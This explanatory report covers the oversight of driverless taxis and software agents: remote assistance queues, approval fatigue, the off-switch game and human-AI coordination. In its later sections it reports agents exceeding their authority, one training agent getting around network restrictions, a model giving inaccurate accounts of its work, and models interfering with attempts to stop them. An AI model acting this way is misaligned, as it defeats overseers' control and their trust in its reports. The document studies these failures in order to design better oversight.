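A company can have plenty of agents on an ordinary day and too few in a power cut. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has 3,000 cars on the road and 70 agents, and that each request takes an agent 20 seconds. The number of agents needed is the number of requests per hour multiplied by 20 and divided by 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour.

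| Invented situation | Requests per hour | Agents fully occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour: 3,000 cars make 1 request each | 3,000 | 17 |
| Power cut: 800 cars make 20 requests each | 16,000 | 89 |
| Power cut: the other 2,200 cars make 1 request each | 2,200 | 12 |
| Power cut: whole fleet | 18,200 | 101 |

In an ordinary hour, the agents are busy about 24% of the time, so a manager might reasonably think the company employs too many. If cars requested help independently, 30 agents would be enough about 99.9% of the time, because many cars would be very unlikely to need help at once.

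During the power cut, the requests have a common cause, so they are no longer independent. The fleet needs 101 agents but has only 70. The ratio of cars to agents is still 43 to 1, but fan-out for the 800 affected cars has dropped from 180 to 9. A yearly average would not show this shortage, because one six-hour power cut would raise the average number of agents needed by less than 0.1.

The queue in this example levels off when the average wait reaches about 95 seconds, because a car that is already waiting makes no new requests. By then, about 330 cars are waiting at any moment, about 280 of them in the part of the city without power, possibly in the middle of junctions.

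The real situation could be worse than this arithmetic suggests, because a waiting car can create more requests. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may help a car that still can't move, because the request from the car blocking it came later. Smith suggests that staff may need to free particular cars first to clear the jam, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

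He also suggests that cars might have lost their mobile connection or rejected all the advice that agents gave. Waymo's account confirms a backlog but does not rule out either as an additional cause. The causes need different remedies, since hiring more agents would not help a car that cannot reach them.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo said it was updating its whole fleet's software to tell cars about power cuts in their area, so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans, work with the mayor's office and update its training for emergency crews.

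The software change should help because it lengthens neglect time where many cars need help at once. If the 800 cars in the example made 5 requests an hour instead of 20, the whole fleet would need about 34 agents instead of 101, and the existing 70 could cope easily. The company could instead keep 31 more agents on standby to similar effect, but that would be expensive for an event that might happen once a year, and the agents would still be too busy to make good decisions.

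The disadvantage is that cars now make some decisions that Waymo once thought a person should check. Before relying on the update, the company could compare the cars' choices at dark junctions with the answers its agents gave during earlier power cuts, and examine each disagreement. The update also addresses only one cause of simultaneous requests. An earthquake could also block roads and bring down the phone network, and information about the power cut would not help a car determine which bridges are safe.

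A queue matters less if cars wait somewhere harmless. A taxi that pulls into a side street before requesting help can wait 95 seconds without delaying anyone except its passenger. Smith says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at SAE Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it has not reached a safe state without human help. He said he did not know exactly what Waymo's cars do while they wait. His argument is useful for judging a fallback, whatever label the company uses, because a fleet with a poor fallback needs a prompt answer to every request.

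### A wrong answer about a school bus

A quick answer can also be wrong. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car approached a school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for those signals.

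The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed. The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Markey's report uses this incident to challenge the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence, which Waymo does not require of its staff abroad, or saw an outdated image. The agent's location makes the first explanation unlikely. The second also seems weak, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so an image 150 milliseconds old should have shown them too. The agent may have misread the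 scene or the question.

The incident contradicts the strongest form of the companies' claim, and there is a general reason to expect this kind of failure. A car can reject advice that conflicts with what its sensors clearly show, such as a path through a pedestrian. But this ability gives the least protection when the car most needs a person, because the car asks questions when it is unsure and may then have little evidence for rejecting a wrong answer.

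A developer could measure this by giving cars wrong answers in simulation and recording how many they reject. It should report cases where the sensor data contradicted the answer separately from cases where the car had low confidence, because the average rejection rate could be high even if the rate for school buses was low. For questions where a wrong "no" could kill a child, the developer could also require a second agent to agree, or keep the car stopped until the bus moves. Both would cause delays, and using two agents per question would double the demand on staff during a surge.

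### Rules for remote staff

Markey's report, published on 31 March 2026, found no federal standards for remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced the same day that he had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate. He also promised a bill on where remote staff work, their qualifications, latency and reporting. The office also says that his separate AV Safety Data Act, introduced in January, would require companies to report unplanned stoppages and the miles their vehicles travel.

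After the power cut, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was drafting rules on the safety, accountability and responsiveness of remote drivers, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. In the same article, Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 study of uncrewed aircraft and now works at George Mason University, called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman also want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

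A limit on latency would do little to prevent another jam like San Francisco's. In the invented example, cars wait about 95 seconds for an agent, while a message takes 250 milliseconds to reach Waymo's staff abroad. Reports of unplanned stoppages would be more useful because they would show how often cars get stuck, though only afterward.

A regulator could test for the problem in advance by asking the company to replay a city-wide power cut in simulation, with the number of cars it expects to have on the road, and send the resulting requests to the agents normally on duty. The regulator would look at the longest wait, the number of wrong answers and the places where cars stopped. It should repeat the test when the fleet grows, since Waymo's confirmation checks had worked until too many cars sent requests at once.

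## Authority, approval and stopping in software agents

A software agent may need a human decision in the middle of almost any office task, whereas remote staff help a driverless taxi with a fairly narrow set of situations, such as blocked lanes and dark traffic lights. The agent can also run hundreds of commands between messages, so a programmer can't carefully approve each one while it moves her company's billing code. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which actions the agent may take alone, which need consent, and how to stop it.

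### Authority, capability and access

An agent's *delegated authority* is the set of actions it may take without asking. This differs from its capability, which is what it can do competently, and its technical access, which is what its passwords and permissions let it do. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to copy the billing records to a new database. The agent is capable of deleting the old records and has the access to do it, but she only asked for a copy, so deletion is outside its authority.

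In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) object to ranking agents on a single scale of autonomy, because improving a model and giving it broader access are different changes with different risks. They point out that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, while a weak model can hold broad credentials.

A software agent can often do more than it is authorized to do, because its permissions are broader than the request. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

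Developers can also write down an agent's authority and enforce it with separate software. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a specification that lists an application's agents, tools and data, the limits on what the agents may do, and the checkpoints where work pauses for a person. Separate software checks each interaction against those limits, so the design does not rely on the agent to restrain itself. For the billing records, the specification could allow reading from the old database and writing to the new one, and require a pause before any deletion. The checks would not catch a permitted mistake, such as copying every price into the wrong column.

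### Five forms of consent

People can consent to an agent's actions before, during or after the work.

| Form | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | A misunderstood request or a poor method | Problems that appear only once work starts |
| Approving single actions | A dangerous command that the person recognises | Harm from a series of commands that each look safe |
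| Monitoring with a stop button | Visible trouble, such as an agent repeating a failed step | Fast actions, and anything that happens while the person looks away |
| Batch review of finished work | Errors visible in the result, and patterns across many actions | Damage that nobody can undo by then |
| Questions from the agent | Gaps the agent recognises, such as a missing password | Mistakes the agent makes confidently |

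*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines most of these controls. The agent first writes a plan in ordinary sentences, which the user can edit and must accept before work starts. For example, if the agent plans to buy a laptop charger on Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft officially sells it can change the website. While the agent works, the user can pause it or take over its browser. The agent also needs approval for high-stakes steps, such as confirming a booking.

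Mozannar and colleagues found it harder to decide when the agent should interrupt the user. The agent's instructions allow it to ask questions only after other parts of the system have failed at the task. The team had no data showing the right moment to interrupt, so they chose this wording through informal testing. They suggest that experiments with simulated users could help to choose a better setting.

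### When asking is worth the cost

A simple rule compares the expected benefit of a question with its cost. The agent should ask if

chance of error × loss × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of asking

Suppose a wrong action would lose $500, a reviewer catches 80% of wrong actions, and each question costs $1 of the reviewer's time. If the agent has a 1% chance of being wrong, asking saves an expected 0.01 × $500 × 0.8 = $4, so it should ask. If the chance is 0.1%, asking saves only $0.40, so it should go ahead. The break-even point is a 0.25% chance of error.

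The rule leaves out the cost of good actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If the reviewer rejects 2% of good actions and each rejection wastes $20, this adds about $0.40 to the cost of every question. Asking is still justified in the 1% case, but the break-even chance of error rises to about 0.35%.

The loss from an irreversible action is the damage left after people have repaired what they can. Deleting a table with a tested backup might cost $20 in staff time, while deleting the only copy might cost $50,000. With a 0.1% chance of error, asking is worth less than 2 cents in the first case and $40 in the second. The rule therefore works as long as the agent knows whether a backup exists. Making the action reversible is often cheaper, for example by renaming the old table and deleting it a month later.

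The rule is less suitable for losses that a company could not survive. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million, a question is worth $0.80, which is 20 cents less than it costs to ask, so under the rule the agent would not ask. A small firm that the loss would bankrupt has good reason to pay the extra 20 cents. It could require consent for every irreversible action that might lose more than a set amount, whatever the estimated chance of error.

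Requiring an agent to ask before irreversible actions need not produce many questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who build on its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, so an agent that asked before each one would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions. The figure is approximate because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could see only part of each customer's system. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo many changes, so other kinds of work may need more questions.

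The rule has a bigger problem when an agent misjudges its own error rate. Suppose the agent estimates its chance of error at 0.1% when the true figure is 1%. It never asks, and over 10,000 actions it makes about 100 errors, which cost $50,000. Asking every time would have cost $10,000 and prevented $40,000 of those losses, so the agent's overconfidence costs $30,000.

A developer should therefore estimate error rates from records of similar actions, not from the agent's own estimate. If an agent has made 300 deletions without an error, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, which is high enough to justify asking. It would need about 1,200 deletions without an error to bring that upper limit down to the 0.25% break-even point. The developer should restart the count after changing the model. Even a long record is of little use for predicting how the agent will handle a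 web page that an attacker has written to mislead it.

### What reviewers miss

The 80% catch rate in the example is optimistic. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, each with 12 participants who worked at a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could change its plan, interrupt it and check its work.

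| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online shopping basket | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. In the one failed pizza attempt, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket when there were only two.

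Approval of the plan could not have prevented the aquarium error, because nobody knew at that point that the agent would fail to find a price. The agent could have prevented the error by asking a question, but only if it had treated the missing price as a reason to ask.

The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a short text with links to evidence, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Plan approval has the same weakness, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

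For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with each item linked to the evidence, and compared it with the original display. Twelve new participants used both to judge answers, half of which were wrong.

| Measure | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
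| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The improvement in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. Accuracy improved because they rejected two fewer right answers. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident about it with the new interface. One possible reason is that it showed a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as complete, even if that record was wrong.

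A study of 12 people is too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm, but its catch rate of 13 in 24, or 54%, is useful for testing the asking rule. If an error would lose $500 and the chance of error is 1%, a review at that catch rate would be worth about $2.70. Four minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour costs $4, so reviewing every result would cost more than it saved. If half of the results were wrong, as in the study, reviewing them all would save far more than it cost.

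### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take a single action. That figure alone does not prove fatigue, since most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they have something substantial to consider. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users avoid the requests by starting in a mode that skips permission checks.

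In a controlled coding experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers, and partway through each session one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated check that reviews each action before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands.

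These catch rates change the result of the asking rule. The table keeps the $500 loss and the $1 cost of asking.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Value of asking at a 1% chance of error | Chance of error at which asking breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 80% | $4.00 | 0.25% |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | $0.85 | 1.2% |
| All testers | 13.6% | $0.68 | 1.5% |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | $0.25 | 4% |

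At the testers' average catch rate, a 1% chance of error no longer justifies asking a question. Each unnecessary question may also make the reviewer less likely to catch the next error, an effect that the rule leaves out when applied to one question at a time.

The experiment may understate how many dangerous commands programmers catch, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer with real billing records. If programmers caught three times as many as the testers did, asking them at a 1% chance of error would be worth $2.04 and would again be justified. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it published the results to support making the automated check the default. It does not report how often the check blocked safe commands in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%.

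Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so differences between users or tasks may explain part of the gap.

Having a person review every action in addition to the automated check would have added little protection. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have caught 943, compared with 937 for the check alone. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful cases, and Anthropic's design partly follows this idea. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns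 to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it said most of its Claude apps would follow the next week.

### How experienced users supervise

People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. In a study of agent autonomy published in February 2026, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

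Anthropic infers that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but the interruption rate does not measure how many errors people catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who try the product and leave.

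The agent also stops itself, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In a separate sample of 500,000 completed turns, it stopped in 35% of cases to offer a choice between approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague request and in 11% to get approval before acting. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests it has some ability to recognise uncertainty, although Anthropic notes that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. A developer could test this ability by giving an agent a set of vague and clear requests and counting how often it asks about each. The developer would also need to count the agent's confident errors, which don't appear in a log of questions.

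### An international principle on oversight

In May 2026, AI companies, researchers and government safety institutes met in Singapore to discuss AI safety research and how to manage agents. The resulting principle on human oversight is that, because people cannot approve every action in a long task, they should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. People can approve actions at checkpoints, monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use other AI systems to help them. Developers can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

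The principle fits with the asking rule, which also depends on the chance of error and how much damage would remain. But it sets no standard for how much evidence of reliability is enough, and a developer could satisfy its wording with a checkpoint where reviewers catch one in seven dangerous commands. A regulator or customer applying it would need to ask for the measured catch rate at each checkpoint and the number of similar actions used to justify any decision to remove a checkpoint.

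The same meeting produced the principle that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. The stop control should therefore run on separate software, because a command that only asks the agent to stop depends on the agent's cooperation.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, presents a simple model of when a machine would have a reason to cooperate. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what the person values but is uncertain what that is.

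Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10, while switching off is worth 0.

- If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it defers to a perfect judge, the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.
- If the judge makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, the expected value is 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4.

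Each extra 10 percentage points of error reduces the value of deferring by 1. At 40% error, deferring is worth the same as acting, and above that acting is better. The robot has a reason to defer only because it is uncertain. If it were certain that the action was good, even a perfect judge could add nothing.

The example depends on four assumptions, any of which can be false: the robot shares the person's goal, its probabilities are correct, the person understands the proposed action, and asking and switching off have no drawbacks.

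The main objection is that the robot loses its reason to defer as it becomes more confident. When the possible gain and loss are equal, deferring is better only if the judge's error rate is lower than the chance that the action is bad. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good would defer only to a judge who is right more than 99% of the time. If its confidence is mistaken, it stops deferring when the person most needs to intervene. The asking rule has the same weakness when an agent underestimates its error rate.

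Approval fatigue weakens the case for deferring in a different way. If a tired reviewer approves every good action and stops 13.6% of bad ones, like the average tester in Anthropic's experiment, deferring is worth about 2.5, only slightly more than acting. If asking reduces that value by 1, acting is better. A machine built to maximise expected value would therefore have less reason to wait for an inattentive reviewer.

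The robot might also influence the judge by describing a bad action as a good one. Switching an agent off can do harm, for example if it is halfway through moving a database. A designer could include that harm in the model, but someone would have to estimate it for each stage of the task.

Finally, developers train today's software agents rather than program them to make this calculation. The game can help set goals by showing when an ideal machine should defer, but it does not predict what a particular agent will do. In some laboratory tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to stop them, which is another reason to keep the stop control outside the agent. Zhu and Cai warn that even an available takeover button does not prove effective control.

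### OpenAI's decisions to hold back models

OpenAI faced these problems with its own agents in 2026, when it paused internal use of a model built for long tasks and later restored it. Such a pause withdraws a model's authority without changing what it can do. Before restoring that authority, a developer needs evidence that the model or the controls around it have improved.

A later incident shows why a stop also has to be fast. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further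 precautions. An automatic stop triggered by the alert would have shortened the delay, but it would also interrupt some harmless runs.

A week later, OpenAI shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In the company's tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

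An agent's inaccurate reports make the authority problem worse because they undermine batch review as well as questions. A reviewer who reads that an agent only copied the billing records has little reason to check whether it deleted any. The database's logs would be better evidence than the agent's summary.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026) reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. A persistent agent whose password is rejected might look for another one, and using it could complete the task but exceed the agent's authority.

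The news reports do not give the rate at which the model exceeded its scope, so outsiders cannot compare it with earlier models. A developer could use two sets of tasks to test whether an agent stops and continues when it should. In the first, the only way around an obstacle would be outside the agent's authority, so it should stop and ask. In the second, the agent would have permission to use a harder route, so it should continue. A model that improved on the second set but got worse on the first would need tighter controls, however many tasks it completed.

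Digital Trends reported that, after shelving the release, OpenAI planned to investigate what caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model. OpenAI could use the findings in later versions of GPT-6.

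## Coordinating with teammates, bystanders and emergency crews

A programmer who approves or stops an agent's work is overseeing it, because she is allowed to correct the agent but it isn't allowed to correct her. In *coordination*, each party adjusts to the other. When a driverless taxi and a cyclist reach a narrow gap at the same time, neither can overrule the other, so one has to slow down and the other has to notice. A system can be easy to oversee but hard to coordinate with. For example, the taxi's remote staff may be able to stop it easily while the cyclist has to guess what it will do.

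### Cooperation and collaboration

EASA distinguishes two ways a person and an AI system can work together. In *cooperation*, at Level 2A, the system helps the user reach the user's own goal. Designers decide in advance who does what, and the system reports its decisions and actions, but the user and system don't need a shared understanding of the situation. In *collaboration*, at Level 2B, they pursue a shared goal, share what they know and can change both the plan and the division of tasks as they go. EASA's example of collaboration is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a single human pilot.

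A virtual co-pilot needs many more capabilities. Under EASA's objectives, it should detect when the pilot's plan is worse than an available alternative, give reasons for the alternative and handle a refusal. It should also detect poor decisions made under time pressure, possibly by recognizing stress in the pilot's voice.

Two of these objectives conflict. EASA wants the shared picture of the situation to reflect the pilot's, and wants the system to change its picture when the pilot asks. But a pilot who has misidentified a failed engine needs a system that still has the correct engine identified. If the system overwrites its reading, it has no basis for warning the pilot. A safer design would store the pilot's correction beside the system's reading and show both whenever they lead to different actions.

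### Four conditions for joint activity

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from what people need to act together. They have to agree to work together, predict each other, influence each other's actions and maintain common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. A machine can meet some of these conditions but only appear to meet others.

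The agreement to work together is usually unspoken, so partners rely on small signals to show that they are still taking part. A human co-pilot who becomes too busy to watch the fuel says so. Software can also report that it has stopped doing a task, and an engineer can check that it does by overloading it. But if software breaks the agreement, only the company behind it can be held responsible, because software, unlike a co-pilot, has no licence or reputation to lose.

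People and machines that work together need to be able to predict each other. On routine work, a machine can be more predictable than a human colleague, although a software update can undo overnight what people have learned about how it behaves. Predicting people is harder for the machine. A self-driving taxi that learned from recordings of pedestrians will probably do worst with people who behave differently from those in the recordings, such as a firefighter walking backwards with a hose.

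Common ground is the condition an agent can most easily appear to meet without meeting it. If a programmer tells an agent that the billing table has moved, the agent may reply "Understood" and later write to the old table. The reply shows only that the model produced a suitable sentence. A better test is to change a fact halfway through a task and check whether the agent's later actions reflect the change. EASA calls the machine's information about a situation "situation representation" to avoid personifying AI.

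EASA also separates *misunderstanding*, where a listener cannot recover the literal meaning of a message, from *misinterpretation*, where the listener fills a gap in a way the speaker did not intend. Software can often detect a misunderstanding, such as one caused by a garbled radio message, and ask for a repeat. Misinterpretation is harder to detect because the listener thinks the message was clear. If a firefighter shouts "move!" at a taxi and it announces "pulling forward to the kerb", she has a chance to object before it drives over her hose.

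Machines do best on directability because engineers can build and test controls. But in joint activity machines also direct people, which creates another risk. A tired pilot may follow an instruction that sounds confident but is wrong, which is another case of automation bias.

### The case against "teammate"

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, an early paper on Coactive Design by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes the hope that machines will work less like tools and more like teammates. EASA expects AI systems to "soon become teammates", though the same document avoids personifying them.

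Joe, O'Hara and colleagues point out in *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* that much of this research takes its idea of a good team player from human teams. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has long objected to this comparison. He argues that designers who imitate a human partner neglect what computers do better than people, and that the word "teammate" blurs who is responsible. Someone who thinks of an agent as a colleague may also assume it will point out mistakes, even though nobody built it to do so.

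One argument for calling an AI system a "teammate" is that the comparison with teams led researchers to ask that systems report when they are about to fail and check what their user is trying to achieve, which few tools do. But engineers can set these requirements without using the word. For example, they can require a system to report within two seconds that it has stopped monitoring the fuel.

### Training with copies

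In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well AI agents work with unfamiliar people in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a cramped kitchen. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver as many servings as they can. Some agents had learned by *self-play*, practising with copies of themselves. Others had practised with a model that imitated recorded human play.

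The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves. They did significantly worse with the model of a human player than agents trained to work with that model did. The experiment with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

One explanation is that copies settle on conventions that people don't share. Suppose two cooks meet in a corridor and can pass only if both keep right or both keep left. If each copy keeps right with probability *p*, then keeping right succeeds with probability *p* and keeping left with probability 1 − *p*. Early in training, *p* is close to 0.5. If chance pushes it to 0.52, keeping right succeeds slightly more often, so training strengthens that habit in both copies until *p* is close to 1. Another training run could just as easily end with *p* close to 0.

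Agents from both runs score almost perfectly when paired with copies of themselves. But if 90% of people keep right, the agent from the second run gets past only 10% of them. Self-play is less risky in a game like chess, where an unfamiliar opponent's mistakes help the machine, than in a shared kitchen, where an unfamiliar partner's mistakes hurt both players.

Conventions may explain less of the Overcooked results than this example suggests. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Tobias Gessler and colleagues also trained agents on situations that an unfamiliar partner might cause. Separately trained agents then worked well together, which suggests that many of the earlier failures probably came from situations the agents had never practised, such as an onion on an unexpected counter. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game is a poor test of coordination and built a harder one in which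 the cooks have different information.

Kunal Jha and colleagues (2025) also found that variety in training helps. Their agent practised with only one partner, but in a huge range of computer-generated kitchens. Although it trained on no human data, it worked better with real people than agents trained by competing methods. But a kitchen game is very different from a street or a cockpit, where a bad partner can hurt someone. More generally, a system's high score with copies of itself gives developers little evidence of how it will do with people it has never met.

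### Language-model agents as partners

Agents built on language models start with an advantage because they learn from human writing and can discuss a plan in words. In *Collaborative Gym* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues compared agents that work with a person throughout a task with agents that work alone. Real users preferred the collaborative agent's result 86% of the time for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for literature reviews. Working together may have helped most with travel plans because they depend heavily on the traveller's tastes.

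However, agents that can talk to each other may still coordinate badly. For *CooperBench* (2026), Arpandeep Khatua and colleagues gave pairs of coding agents related features to add to the same program. On average, the pairs succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent that did both jobs. Agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke promises and misjudged what their partners would do. These are failures of agreement, common ground and predictability. Newer models may do better than the 2025 models tested. The experiment also did not include human partners, who might notice a broken promise sooner or trust it for longer.

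### Are people and AI better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They compared each human-AI combination with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. They report the difference as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. A negative value means the combination did worse.

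| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that create content | +0.19 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person alone | −0.54 |
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from −0.39 to −0.07. If scores follow a bell curve, −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores. The figure for creating content is less certain, because only about a tenth of the results came from those tasks and its confidence interval includes zero.

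A person and an AI working together can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and a person alone would get 800. The person reviews the AI's answers and corrects 60 of its 100 mistakes, but also overturns 90 of its 900 right answers. Together they get 900 + 60 − 90 = 870 right. A company that compared this only with the person's 800 would conclude that the partnership works. To beat the AI, the person has to recognize which of its answers are likely to be wrong, so that they correct more mistakes than they introduce.

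The experiments measured task performance, and few included the rare disasters for which a reviewer may be worth having. Their average therefore does not show that people should leave every decision to a machine that outperforms them. Most of the studies also predate current language models.

Later results are mixed, partly because the studies made different comparisons. In a 2025 field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that individuals with AI did as well on product ideas as two-person teams without AI. The experiment had no AI-only condition, so it cannot show whether people with AI did better than AI alone.

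Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), at the University of Oxford, compared language models working alone with members of the public using them. The 1,298 participants had to work out what might be wrong in a described medical case. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual sources. Users often left out details that the model needed, and did not always pick up the right suggestion when the model made it. Testing only the model would not reveal these problems. The models were from 2024, but a more knowledgeable model would not by itself fix this, since the models already did well alone.

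### Pedestrians and passengers

Unlike Bean's participants, pedestrians have not agreed to use an autonomous system, and they may not know that an approaching car is driverless. Human drivers sometimes wave people across, so researchers have designed lights, text and symbols for the outside of driverless cars to replace the wave.

Pedestrians may not have much need for displays on autonomous vehicles that advise them whether to cross. In a 2017 experiment, Michael Clamann, Missy Cummings and a colleague fitted a van with such a display. The participants mostly relied on the van's distance, as they would with an ordinary car.

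A signal can also make people less careful. Anees Ahamed Kaleefathullah and colleagues put 60 people in a simulator where an approaching car turned on a light when it was yielding. After many correct signals, the light came on but the car did not yield, and 35% of participants walked into the road the first time this happened. The light had raised participants' trust, and many had stopped checking whether the car was slowing down. They knew the simulated car couldn't hurt them, so the share on a real street might be lower.

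The safest signal may therefore be the car's movement, such as braking early enough for people to see it. If a developer adds a light, it should show only what the car is doing, such as stopping. A "safe to cross" message could be wrong even when the car is stopping, because another vehicle may be coming in the next lane.

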